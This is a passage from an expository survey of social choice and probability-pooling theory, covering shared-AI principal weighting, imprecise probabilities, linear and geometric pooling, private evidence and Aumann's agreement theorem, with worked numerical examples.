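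If two principals start with equal weights and give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights become 4:1 when the system observes the event and 1:4 when it observes the opposite. If they also give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a second observation, and both treat it as independent of the first, that observation would move the ratio from 4:1 to 16:1.

If the principals have the same utilities, the weighted sum is the expected utility of a single agent who started out unsure which principal's model of the world was right. The changes in the weights are then ordinary learning by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. If the principals want different things, these changes also determine whose interests the system serves.

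A small difference in forecasting skill can eventually give one principal almost all the weight. Suppose one principal gives a recurring event a probability of 60% each time and the other gives it 50%. If the event happens in 60 of 100 trials, the first principal's weight is about 7.5 times the second's. If it happens in 600 of 1,000, the ratio is more than 500 million to one. The system then has almost no reason to consider what the second principal wants, even though that principal's forecasts were only slightly worse.

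### A fair rule or a settled bet

Suppose two companies share an AI system that will divide 100 hours on a computing cluster between them after a test. Company A assigns a probability of 0.8 to a pass, and Company B assigns 0.2. If each hour is worth the same to both, the optimal policy with equal weights gives all 100 hours to A after a pass and all 100 to B after a failure. Each company expects 80 hours, so both prefer this policy to an even split. If utility instead grows as the logarithm of the hours received, so that each extra hour is worth less than the last, the system gives 80 hours to the company that assigned the higher probability to the actual result and 20 to the other.

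The first policy is a bet, with the cluster as the stake. Whatever belief the companies shared, their expected hours would add up to 100, so they could not both expect more than 50. The observer therefore has no reason under the No-Betting condition to prefer this policy to an even split. But unlike the race, the bet does not reduce the total hours, and both companies chose it.

The principals' consent is the best argument for letting the weights shift. Critch assumes that they know about each other's disagreement, so neither is tricked into the arrangement. The policy may also persuade them to share a system. If A is confident that events will prove it right, it may refuse a deal with permanently equal weights and build a rival system instead. In that case, it could be reasonable to accept the bet in order to secure cooperation.

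The argument is much weaker when the people affected have not agreed to bet. A public agency that adopted such a policy would gradually stop serving citizens who had made poor predictions, even about matters unrelated to their needs. Even willing principals may be staking more than they intended, because the loser has less influence over everything the system does afterwards, instead of losing a fixed sum as in an ordinary bet.

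The system could instead reset the weights to equal values after each observation. It would then satisfy Belief Irrelevance at every choice, and B's needs would count as much as A's however badly B had predicted the test. In the example with logarithmic utilities, this would produce an even split whatever the result, but both companies considered an even split worse than the 80–20 policy when they made their agreement. Full unanimity about the plan is therefore incompatible with equal concern at each step. Companies that still want to back their forecasts could bet money on the test and leave the system's weights alone.

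## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

An observer that adds up expected utilities keeps full unanimity but has no probabilities of its own. It could instead keep probabilities but use a set of distributions rather than a single one. Suppose two auditors put the chance of serious harm from a release at 1% and 3%. If the observer averages these figures, it reports 2%, as it would if both auditors had said 2%, so readers can't tell whether the auditors disagreed. A report of "1% to 3%" shows the disagreement.

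A belief set is the set of probability distributions that someone considers plausible. When only two states matter, it is a range for the probability of one of them. Economists usually assume that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them.

### Two ways to decide

Suppose the observer's range for the probability of serious harm, *q*, is 1% to 3%. The observer assigns a utility of 1 to a harmless release, −50 to a release that causes serious harm and 0 to no release. The observer could also permit a limited release, with a utility of 0.4 if harmless and −10 otherwise. The expected utility is 1 − 51*q* for the full release and 0.4 − 10.4*q* for the limited one.

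| | Chance of harm 1% | Chance of harm 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +0.49 | −0.53 |
| Limited release | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

One rule is to prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* builds on this rule by dropping the axiom that any two acts can be compared. Under this rule, the limited release beats no release. But the full release is better than either alternative at 1% and worse than both at 3%, so the observer can't rank it against them. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to the full release would not make it the preferred option.

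The worst-case rule ranks each act by its lowest expected utility in the range. The limited release comes first at 0.09, then no release at 0, then the full release at −0.53. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares these two rules with four others.

### When the parties have ranges too

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) applies the every-distribution rule to the parties as well as the observer. In its example, the European Commission evaluates a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of at least 4°C of warming under this policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%.

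The full condition requires the Commission to share any preference that both governments hold under every distribution in their respective sets. If the parties' utilities are independent, the condition holds exactly when the observer's utilities are a weighted sum of theirs and its belief set lies inside the set of every party with a positive weight. The Commission's probability must therefore stay between 40% and 50%.

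The proof is close to Mongin's. For each distribution in the observer's set, the weighted-sum equation must hold for some choice of one distribution from each party's set. Because the utilities are independent, the distribution chosen for any party with non-zero weight must again equal the observer's, so the observer's distribution belongs to that party's set.

Overlapping sets also remove the kind of agreement that troubled Mongin. Under any distribution in the overlap, all the parties would still prefer the act they agree on, so their agreement passes the No-Betting test. But if the French range were 10% to 30%, there would be no overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. If every party has a different single probability, one of them is again a dictator, even though the observer was free to use a range.

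The full condition also rewards overconfidence. Suppose one auditor says the risk is exactly 2% and another says it is between 1% and 5%. An observer that gives both auditors weight must use exactly 2%. The more cautious auditor has no influence on the figure, so an auditor who wanted more influence could claim more precision.

Danan and colleagues therefore also study a common-taste condition, which applies only when all the parties have the same utilities for the possible outcomes, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The observer's utilities must still be a weighted sum, but its belief set may now be any part of the range that the parties' sets span together, including any gaps between them. The Commission may use anything from 10% to 60%, even if the French range shrinks to 10–30%. The condition always gives some guidance, but not much, since the Commission could use the whole range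 or settle on 12%.

### Observers who judge by the worst case

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, give each party a single distribution and let only the observer have a range, because the observer's uncertainty comes from the parties' disagreement. The observer follows the worst-case rule and obeys two conditions, which Li (2022) restates in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*. Lottery Pareto, like the restricted Pareto condition, applies only to acts whose odds everyone agrees on. Likelihood Pareto is event unanimity stated in terms of bets. The two conditions hold exactly when the observer's utilities are a weighted average of the parties' utilities and its belief set contains only weighted averages of their distributions.

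The observer may still leave out some parties' beliefs. To prevent this, Alon and Gayer add a condition called Social Ambiguity Avoidance. Suppose two auditors put the chance that a safeguard holds at 98% and 90%, and a roulette wheel offers a bet that everyone agrees has a 95% chance of winning. Because the second auditor would rather bet on the wheel than on the safeguard, the condition requires the observer to prefer the wheel too, whatever the first auditor thinks. The same applies to any agreed chance of winning above 90%, so the observer's range for the safeguard must reach down to 90%.

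Li derives the same belief set from one condition. The observer must prefer act f to act g if, under some distribution in the set, g is worth less to every party than f is worth under any distribution in the set. If everyone has the utilities in the release example, the full release is worth −0.53 at 3%, while the limited release is worth at least 0.09 throughout the range, so the observer must prefer the limited release. However, the full release is worth 0.49 at 1%, which is more than the limited release is worth anywhere in the range, so a mirror-image condition would require the opposite choice. The observer's caution therefore comes from the choice of condition, which the parties' unanimity doesn't determine.

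### Spurious agreement within a shared range

These problems remain even when all the parties have the same belief set. Danan and colleagues report several proofs that full unanimity is still impossible in this case if everyone ranks all acts in a way that is sensitive to ranges, as the worst-case rule is.

For example, suppose two companies agree that the chance of a system passing a test is between 20% and 80%, and both follow the worst-case rule. One plan gives 100 hours on a computing cluster to company A if the system passes and to company B if it fails. Each company's worst case is an expected 20 hours, so both would prefer a guaranteed 30 hours each, with the cluster idle for the other 40. An observer who adds up their hours prefers the plan, since it always uses 100 hours instead of 60. The companies have the same range of probabilities, but each judges the plan by the end of the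 range that is worse for it.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura find a similar problem under the every-distribution rule. They start from the idea that declining to judge also conveys information. The ordinary Pareto principle ignores that information, so they add a dual principle: if no party considers one act at least as good as another, the observer must not consider it at least as good either.

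In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob in the other. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann is between 20% and 80%.

| | Ann's expected utility from reform | Bob's expected utility from reform |
|---|---|---|
| At 20% | −50 | +10 |
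| At 80% | +10 | −50 |

Neither politician considers the status quo at least as good as the reform under every distribution, so under the dual principle the observer may not either. But with equal weights, the reform has an average utility of −20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever the probabilities. Ann withholds judgement because she prefers the reform under distributions near 80%, and Bob because he prefers it under those near 20%. Their agreement is therefore spurious, even though they have the same beliefs. If the observer uses the politicians' range of probabilities, the conflict arises for any weight on Ann's utilities between one-sixth and five-sixths.

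Kurata and Nakamura prove that, with independent utilities, an observer obeying the dual principle can give weight to more than one party only if those parties all have the same single distribution. The observer can therefore give weight to two politicians who both say "50%", but not to two who both say "20% to 80%". This result is a good reason to reject the unrestricted dual principle, because the observer should not have to withhold judgement about a reform whose losses outweigh its gains in every state.

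Danan and colleagues' positive theorem restricts the dual principle to acts on which the parties' tastes agree. Suppose that both politicians now value the reform at 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ann's range is 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%. Neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo at every probability in their range. Yet under the common-taste condition, the observer could adopt 80% as the only probability and favour the reform.

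The restricted dual principle rules this out. It holds exactly when the observer's utilities are a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and, whichever distribution we choose from each party's set, the observer's set contains at least one weighted average of the chosen distributions. If we choose 60% for Ann and 30% for Bob, the observer's set must contain a probability between 30% and 60%, and any probability in that range makes the reform look bad.

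Under the theorem, the group's range must also include every probability that all the parties' ranges share. If both governments in the climate example choose 45%, any weighted average of their choices is 45%, so the Commission's range must include it. The same is true of every figure from 40% to 50%, where the governments' ranges overlap. The full condition of Danan and colleagues kept the Commission's range within this overlap, and the restricted dual principle requires the range to cover all of it, so a Commission that obeys both must use exactly 40% to 50%.

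Kurata and Nakamura get the same belief sets from a condition that tolerates some differences in taste, provided the agreement would still hold if the parties exchanged beliefs. In a companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), they prove a parallel result for parties who know the odds but are unsure of their own utilities.

### How much overlap the parties need

A belief set classifies each distribution as either plausible or implausible. The graded beliefs in the previous section are more realistic, but Nakamura's impossibility applies to them, and the common-taste repair is hard to extend to them. The penalties attached to the distributions are in units of utility, so changing the scale of a party's utilities also changes its penalties. The observer therefore cannot combine beliefs separately from values unless it first picks two outcomes to fix the scale,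 and the answer depends on which two it picks. Nakamura leaves open whether some other weakening would work.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with a policymaker who must regulate AI while experts make conflicting predictions about its effects. The policymaker also worries that all the experts' models are wrong, and evaluates each act as if an adversary chose the true probabilities, subject to a penalty that grows with their distance from the policymaker's belief set.

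Under the common-taste condition, the observer must choose which part of the combined range to use. Mudekereza assumes that it chooses the part that makes its best act look most valuable, and proves that it will then adopt a single distribution from a single party. In the release example, ignoring the adversary, the observer adopts 1% because its best act is then worth 0.49, compared with 0.09 if it adopts 3% or the whole range. This result seems a better argument against that way of choosing beliefs than against combining them, since an observer that picks beliefs to make its plans look good will favour the optimist.

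The full condition avoids this result only if the parties' sets overlap. If no two sets overlap, the observer must copy one party's utilities and take its beliefs from that party's set. Mudekereza also describes a case in which the overlap produces a compromise. Each party has a best guess and accepts every distribution within a certain distance of it. If the distance is the same for everyone and just large enough for all the sets to meet, they meet at a single weighted average of the best guesses. If the distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, best guesses of 2% and 10% meet at about 5.5%. With a larger distance, the sets would share a range of probabilities.

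### No answer, or the most extreme answer

The every-distribution rule may not settle what a regulator should do. Bewley proposes keeping the status quo unless some alternative is preferred to it. In the release example, a regulator that starts from no release would move to the limited release and stop there. But if the full release has already happened, neither alternative is better under every distribution, so the regulator would leave it in place. The same evidence and values lead to different decisions depending on who acted first, which gives a developer a reason to release early.

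Danan and colleagues instead suggest completing the ranking. They prove that almost any consistent way of doing so scores each act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities, where the weight on the lowest is the degree of caution. If the observer applies the same degree of caution to both releases, it chooses the full release only when that weight is below about 24%. The observer gets an answer and has to state how cautious it is, but the parties' beliefs don't determine the right amount of caution.

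Extreme opinions are a more serious problem. Suppose a third forecaster puts the chance of harm at 20%, and the observer widens its range to include it. The limited release is now worth −1.68 in the worst case, so the worst-case rule chooses no release. Under the every-distribution rule, the observer can no longer rank any of the three options. The worst-case rule also treats high and low estimates differently, because a forecaster who said 0.01% would not affect the decision. Anyone who wants to block a release therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

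Of the conditions above, only Social Ambiguity Avoidance and Li's condition force the observer to include every extreme. If three forecasters say 1%, 3% and 20%, the common-taste condition and its dual allow the observer to use any narrower range between 1% and 20%, or a single figure.

The range can also depend on who disagrees. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a patient asks two doctors and two friends how likely it is that her condition is good. If the doctors both say 50% and the friends say 20% and 80%, she uses a range of 47% to 53% and judges her options by the best case. If the doctors say 20% and 80% and the friends both say 50%, she uses a range of 38% to 62% and judges her options by the worst case. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, likewise argues that a rational person should aim for robust choices rather than avoid uncertain probabilities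 as such, and that this can justify different choices in different contexts.

Narrowing the range this way protects the observer from a careless or strategic forecaster. But the observer must then judge each party's credibility, and the forecaster who says 20% may be the only one who has seen the relevant evidence.

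## Combining probabilities alone, and what private evidence does to unanimity

A forecaster who disagrees with everyone else may have seen evidence that the others lack. Forecasters who agree may also have seen different evidence from one another, and an observer who accepts their shared conclusion can then be badly mistaken. This problem doesn't depend on the forecasters' values, so we can isolate it by supposing that they report only probabilities, which the observer has to combine into a single distribution.

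### Why unanimity leads to averaging

Event unanimity requires the observer to think one event more likely than another whenever all the parties do. In Savage's setting, one can divide events as finely as one likes. Mongin proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that an observer in this setting who satisfies event unanimity must use linear pooling, which is a weighted arithmetic average of the parties' probabilities, even though the condition only concerns comparisons.

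To see why, suppose that A gives events E and F a probability of 20% each, and B gives them 60% each. Because events are finely divisible, we can trim E until everyone's probability for it, including the observer's, has fallen by a thousandth of its value. Both parties think what remains of E is less likely than F, so the observer must too. This holds however slightly we trim E, so the observer's original probability for E can't have exceeded its probability for F. The same argument with E and F swapped shows that the two must be equal. The observer's probability for an event therefore depends only on the parties' probabilities for it. The rest of the proof can then follow the one for the restricted Pareto condition, which shows that the observer's probability must be a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities.

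The converse is easier to prove. If every party gives E a higher probability than F, then E also has the higher probability under any weighted average with no negative weights. In Savage's setting, event unanimity and linear pooling are therefore equivalent. If the observer only has to consider two events equally likely when all the parties do, some weights may be negative.

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* gives another derivation of linear pooling. It assumes that the pooled probability of each event depends only on the parties' probabilities for that event, and that the rule preserves unanimity. For a large class of problems, these assumptions require the rule to be linear, with the same weights for every event. An observer who wants a different rule must let its probability for an event depend on how the parties divide probability among the alternatives.

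### Averaging and learning

Linear pooling can give different results depending on whether the probabilities are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two parties give a hazard probabilities of 10% and 50%, then see a test result that both consider four times likelier if the hazard is real than if it isn't. If an observer averages their original probabilities and updates the average, the result is about 63%. If the parties update first and the observer averages their new probabilities, the result is about 55%.

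The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The parties' odds are 1/9 and 1, and the test result multiplies everyone's odds by four.

| | First party | Second party | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 10% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| After it, if the observer pools first | | | 63% | 57% |
| After it, if the parties update first | 31% | 80% | 55% | 57% |

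Geometric pooling takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities that the parties give to each state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With two parties, equal weights and two states, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the parties' odds. Before the result, the pooled odds are √(1/9 × 1) = 1/3. Multiplying both parties' odds by four also multiplies the pooled odds by four, so the parties get the same answer whether they pool before or after updating on the result.

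Linear pooling gives two answers because updating an average also changes the weights. Suppose the test gives this result 80% of the time if the hazard is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Before the test, the first party gave this result a probability of 26%, and the second gave it 50%. Updating the average shifts the weights from equal to about 34:66, in favour of the second party, which had thought the result more likely. The same shift occurred in Critch's AI system, which gave more weight to principals whose forecasts came true. An observer who averages the updated probabilities with equal weights leaves this shift out.

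The gap between 63% and 55% can make the observer go back on its own plans. For example, suppose a regulator halts a project if the probability of the hazard exceeds 60%. Before the test, it averages the parties' probabilities, finds that this result would put the hazard at 63%, and plans to halt the project if the result appears. When the result does appear, the regulator averages the parties' new probabilities, gets 55%, and lets the project continue, although it has learned nothing it hadn't planned for. Someone could therefore change the decision by choosing when the parties report.

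### Combining beliefs geometrically and values linearly

Since the 1960s, statisticians have discussed External Bayesianity, the requirement that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, applies a similar requirement to the observer's whole ranking of acts. Under his Dynamic Rationality condition, when all the parties learn that an event has happened, the observer's new ranking must be its old ranking conditional on that event. He adds a continuity condition and a unanimity condition called Minimal Pareto, which requires the observer to be indifferent between two acts if all the parties are indifferent between them and agree on the probability of every event.

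The theorem assumes that there is always at least one state that no party rules out. Dietrich proves that the three conditions hold exactly when the observer's utilities are a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted geometric average of theirs. The weights for the probabilities can't be negative and must sum to one. The theorem doesn't hold with exactly two states, because ruling one out leaves nothing uncertain. Dynamic Rationality is then a very weak condition, and averaging the probabilities also satisfies all three conditions. The test result in the hazard example, by contrast, makes one state likelier without ruling out the other. Geometric pooling can handle such evidence too, but so can other rules.

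Dietrich's illustration is a new version of the duel, in which the second man doesn't mind dying. With equal weights, the observer's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 if there is no duel. The first man wins only if he is stronger, while the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
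|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probability | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's probability | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric pool | 50% | 12% | 37% |

The observer values the duel at about −0.75 under both linear and geometric pooling, and so opposes it. Everyone then learns that the second man's weapon is no better. An observer who pools the men's probabilities linearly and then updates the result now values the duel at +0.08, but one who averages the men's updated probabilities values it at −0.19. Under geometric pooling, the value is +0.01 in either order.

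Dietrich chose such a weak unanimity condition because people can agree on a probability for opposing reasons. In his example, everyone in a group thinks leaving the European Union would very likely harm the British economy, so they all want to remain. Some believe the government's advisers predicted this harm and were right, while the rest believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Minimal Pareto doesn't apply because they disagree about the advisers, but the restricted Pareto condition does if they all give the harm the same probability.

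The drawback is that Minimal Pareto rarely applies, since real parties hardly ever agree about everything. Dietrich also conjectures that an observer can't satisfy both Dynamic Rationality and the restricted Pareto condition unless it copies one party's probabilities. The observer would have to use both arithmetic and geometric averages, and these coincide in every case only if one party has all the weight.

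Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. Suppose two auditors both give "no incident" a probability of 48% but disagree about what might cause an incident.

| | No incident | Cyberattack | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| Second auditor | 48% | 1% | 51% |
| Linear pool | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Geometric pool | 77% | 11% | 11% |

Both auditors think an incident is more likely than not, but the geometric pool gives it a probability of only 23%, which violates event unanimity. If the observer had used only two states, "incident" and "no incident", geometric pooling would have given an incident 52%. The pooled probability therefore depends on how finely the observer divides the possibilities. Linear pooling avoids this, which Dietrich considers the best argument for it. But he adds that people often change their own probabilities when someone points out finer distinctions,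 so in practice no rule is fully robust.

A very low probability from one party also has a large effect on a geometric pool. If one party gives a hazard 10% and another gives it one in a million, the linear pool is about 5% and the geometric pool is about one in 3,000. If any party gives an outcome zero probability, the geometric pool is also zero, so each party has a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the lack of such a veto over undesirable outcomes as a disadvantage of linear pooling. A veto may make sense for choosing how a system should behave, but it seems dangerous for estimating risks, because one overconfident party could set a hazard's pooled probability to zero.

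It is also debatable whether the order of pooling and updating should never matter. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, Alice gives 90% probability to no outbreak of a disease and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. An observer who sees only their new opinions might give each possibility 50%. But Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less, and an observer who updates the average of their original opinions gives a severe outbreak 91%. Geometric pooling gives no answer, because between them Alice and Bob had ruled out every state. The paper therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that the order should not matter when the parties had given the event the same probability beforehand. Together with the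 paper's unanimity conditions, this requirement leads back to linear pooling.

The regulator could avoid reversing itself by pooling the parties' probabilities once and then updating the pooled probabilities itself. This works for evidence that everybody sees, but not for evidence that only one party has, because the regulator can't update on evidence it hasn't seen.

### Mongin's urn

Mongin used private evidence to argue that event unanimity is wrong. In his example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Neither sees the other's ball, and an observer sees neither. All three know the proportions in the urn and how the experiment works.

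The observer then asks each person separately how probable it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (none or two). Call this event E, and suppose that one ball in ten is white. E happens exactly when the two balls are the same color, so someone who has drawn a black ball gives it 90%, and someone who has drawn a white ball gives it 10%.

Suppose both people say 10%. A person says 10% only after drawing a white ball, so the observer can work out that both balls were white, the total was two, and E has certainly happened. But both people think E is much less likely than not, so event unanimity requires the observer to think so too. Linear and geometric pooling also both give 10%.

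Both people are right to say 10%, given what each has seen. Mongin concludes that event unanimity isn't compelling, and he doubts that linear pooling is rational. He expects similar problems whenever the parties have different private information, the observer can learn about it only through their probabilities, and the parties don't tell each other those probabilities. The observer must also know enough to interpret the reports. Someone who heard "10%" twice without knowing about the urn would have no reason to conclude that E was certain.

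### Two evaluators with different tests

The same problem arises in ordinary testing, without the unusual event in the urn example. Suppose two evaluators are looking for a dangerous flaw in an AI system, and both start with a 10% probability that it exists. Each runs a different test and reaches 30%. The results are independent in the sense that, if we knew whether the flaw exists, learning one result would not help us predict the other.

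The odds started at 1/9 and each evaluator's odds are now 3/7, so each test multiplied them by 27/7, or about 3.9. With both results, the odds are

1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49,

which is a probability of about 62%. Both evaluators think the flaw probably doesn't exist, while their evidence together suggests that it probably does. No choice of weights would help an observer who used linear or geometric pooling, because when everybody reports 30%, both rules always give 30%.

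Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a general formula for such cases. The combined odds are the product of the two reports' odds divided by the prior odds, the odds from which both parties started. Each report already includes the prior, so without the division the prior would count twice. The formula is exact if both reports are well calibrated, both start from the same prior, and the evidence is independent in the sense above.

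The same two reports can therefore support very different conclusions.

| Shared prior | Effect of each test on the odds of a flaw | Combined probability if both report 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Multiplies them by 3.9 | 62% |
| 30% | None | 30% |
| 50% | Multiplies them by 0.43 | 16% |

The answer also depends on how much the evaluators' evidence overlaps. If both saw exactly the same evidence, it counts only once and the answer stays at 30%. If half the strength of each evaluator's evidence, measured by the change in log odds, comes from a test they both saw, the answer is about 46%. An observer who knows only the two figures can't tell which case applies.

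Multiplying evidence can even make things worse. In the urn, the prior probability of E is 82%, and the formula turns the two reports of 10% into 0.3%, although E is certain. The formula's assumption fails completely here because, although the two draws are independent on their own, each determines the other once we know whether the total is even.

Tammet and colleagues mainly argue that each rule is correct for some way of producing the reports. Linear pooling is exact if the parties describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" may have a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the right answer is 55%.

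One of their examples of geometric pooling involves two evaluation runs that measure how often a model fails. One run finds 12 failures in 20 tasks and the other finds 18 in 20. Each evaluator starts by considering every failure rate equally likely and ends with a distribution over the possible rates. The equal-weight geometric pool of these distributions is the one that a single run with 15 failures in 20 tasks would produce. Multiplying the two distributions instead gives the one for 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is right if the runs used different tasks. Both results are centred on similar rates, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for the pool and 7 for the product. When nobody knows how far the tasks overlapped, geometric pooling is safer because it avoids counting any task twice.

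Linear pooling would instead mix the two distributions. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls mixing "highly democratic", because each distribution keeps its influence, and notes that the result often has several peaks. A mixture is useful if the evaluators may have measured different things, but it is a poor summary if they measured the same failure rate and their results differed only by chance.

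Tammet and colleagues also simulated the cost of choosing the wrong rule for bettors who divide their money between "yes" and "no" according to their pooled probability. When the sources had independent evidence and the prior was 50%, after 100 rounds a bettor who averaged would have about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplied. When only one of two readings applied, the bettor who multiplied would fall behind the one who averaged by about the same factor.

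These differences are easy to miss if one checks only whether an event is more likely than not. With a prior of 50%, linear pooling, geometric pooling and multiplication all put an event above 50% exactly when the two reports sum to more than 100%. But people act to prevent catastrophes at much lower probabilities. Suppose the prior is 1%, two evaluators report 2% and 6%, and a regulator intervenes above 5%. Linear pooling gives 4%, geometric pooling gives 3.5%, and multiplication, which treats the evaluators' evidence as independent, gives 11%, so the regulator intervenes only under multiplication.

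### Complementary ignorance

In the testing example, the evaluators agree because each lacks the other's result. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance and show that it also defeats the restricted Pareto condition.

In their example, someone draws a card at random from a deck that includes one Joker. Alice and Bob both first assign a probability of 49% to a red suit, 49% to a black suit and 2% to the Joker. They must choose between a bet on "suit card" and a bet on "Joker", and will split any winnings equally. Alice then privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red.

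| | Red suit | Joker | Black suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 96% | 4% | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 4% | 96% |

Both now give "suit card" a probability of 96% and the Joker 4%, so they prefer the bet on "suit card". Because they agree on these probabilities and have the same utilities, the restricted Pareto condition requires the observer to prefer that bet too. But the card is neither black nor red, so it must be the Joker, and the bet on "suit card" is certain to lose.

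The restriction was meant to exclude agreements in which opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out. Here the values are not opposed, and the beliefs that matter for the bets are identical. The condition fails because it depends only on the probabilities of winning and losing, not on the evidence behind them. Mongin and Pivato extend the objection to later proposals, including Alon and Gayer's conditions and the common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues.

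Mongin and Pivato respond to the objection that these conditions concern only the opinions people hold before they receive private information. They argue that this distinction is partly a matter of convention, because the starting point in one problem is the result of earlier learning in another. When a government wants to combine the opinions of citizens and experts, those opinions nearly always reflect past experience. Another possible objection is that the observer should average Alice's and Bob's original probabilities and then update on what their new ones reveal. This gives the right answer, but the averaging contributes nothing to it.

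Geometric pooling handles the Joker correctly. Alice's zero rules out a black suit and Bob's rules out a red one, so all the probability goes to the Joker. Dietrich's theorem covers private learning of this kind, as long as every party has some weight. The method also works for the urn if both people give a probability for each possible pair of draws. Only "white and white" has a positive probability for both, so the pool makes it certain. It works for the two evaluators if they give a probability for each combination of flaw and test results, and the pool then gives the flaw 62%.

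But parties who reported in such detail would already have revealed their evidence. Pivato and Tchouante make a similar point about the restricted Pareto condition. An observer who knows the parties' beliefs well enough to apply the condition can see which states each party has ruled out, and can combine that information directly. Pivato and Tchouante also object that averaging hides this information. An observer who has only two figures of 30%, however, can't recover the evidence behind them.

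Mongin and Pivato's own proposal avoids the problem by separating uncertainty into two sources and applying the Pareto principle only to the one on which everybody's probabilities agree. The observer's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but its probabilities for the other source, on which the parties may differ, need not be related to theirs. Mongin and Pivato say that this doesn't fully solve complementary ignorance, but that it at least doesn't give a wrong answer.

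### When the observer can trust agreement again

The simplest remedy is for the parties to share their evidence. If the two evaluators exchange test results, both move to 62%, and linear pooling, geometric pooling and event unanimity all give the observer that figure.

Sharing the probabilities can be enough. If the two people in the urn example tell each other "10%", each can infer that the other drew a white ball. Both then become certain of E, and announcing their new probabilities changes nothing. The evaluators can do the same if each knows that the other started from 10% and ran an independent test.

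In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem about where such exchanges end. Suppose that two parties started from the same prior and that their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on indefinitely. Then the two probabilities must be equal.

To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between A and B. A's probability for the event must be the same figure, *a*, whichever private evidence compatible with C A has, since otherwise that figure would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given C alone is an average over these possibilities, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, it equals B's figure, *b*, so *a* equals *b*.

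The proof also shows why event unanimity becomes safe. An observer who has the same prior and knows only C should give the event the same probability as the parties do. Mongin conjectures that no weaker condition is enough in general, and that for any fixed number of exchanges there is an example where unanimity still misleads.

Even when people's probabilities are common knowledge, they can learn more by sharing their evidence. Suppose that two people each toss a fair coin in secret, and someone else secretly rolls a die. Whichever way their own coin landed, each person gives a probability of 5/12, or about 42%, that the coins match and the die doesn't show a six. They can announce this figure forever without learning anything. But if they showed each other the coins and these matched, the probability would be 5/6. An observer who hears only the announcements should accept 42%, but should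 ask to see the coins if that's possible.

The theorem also requires a common prior, and a developer and an outside auditor may not have one. Parties with different priors can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Mongin and Pivato report results by Nehring and by Chambers and Hayashi, who applied the full Pareto principle only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers one act to another. Even then, if the observer also respects statewise dominance, the parties must share a prior over the events that can be common knowledge.

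### Medians and linked estimates

Many people expect a large group to be accurate even if its members never exchange evidence. In 1907 Francis Galton reported a contest at an agricultural fair, where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, assume that people's judgements are independent given the truth and equally reliable, and that each judgement is less than 50% likely to be too high and less than 50% likely to be too low. They prove that the median then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and in the limit is always right.

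Galton's visitors erred in both directions, so their errors largely cancelled out. But when a flaw is real, evaluators who each hold a small part of the evidence all err in the same direction, by staying too close to the prior. If ten evaluators with independent evidence each moved from 10% to 30%, the median would be 30%, but their combined evidence would put the probability of the flaw above 99.99%.

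Dietrich and List also point out that when experts estimate quantities that depend on one another, the medians or averages of their estimates can be inconsistent even when each expert's are not. In their example, three experts each give consistent estimates of a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. The median output per worker times the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion.

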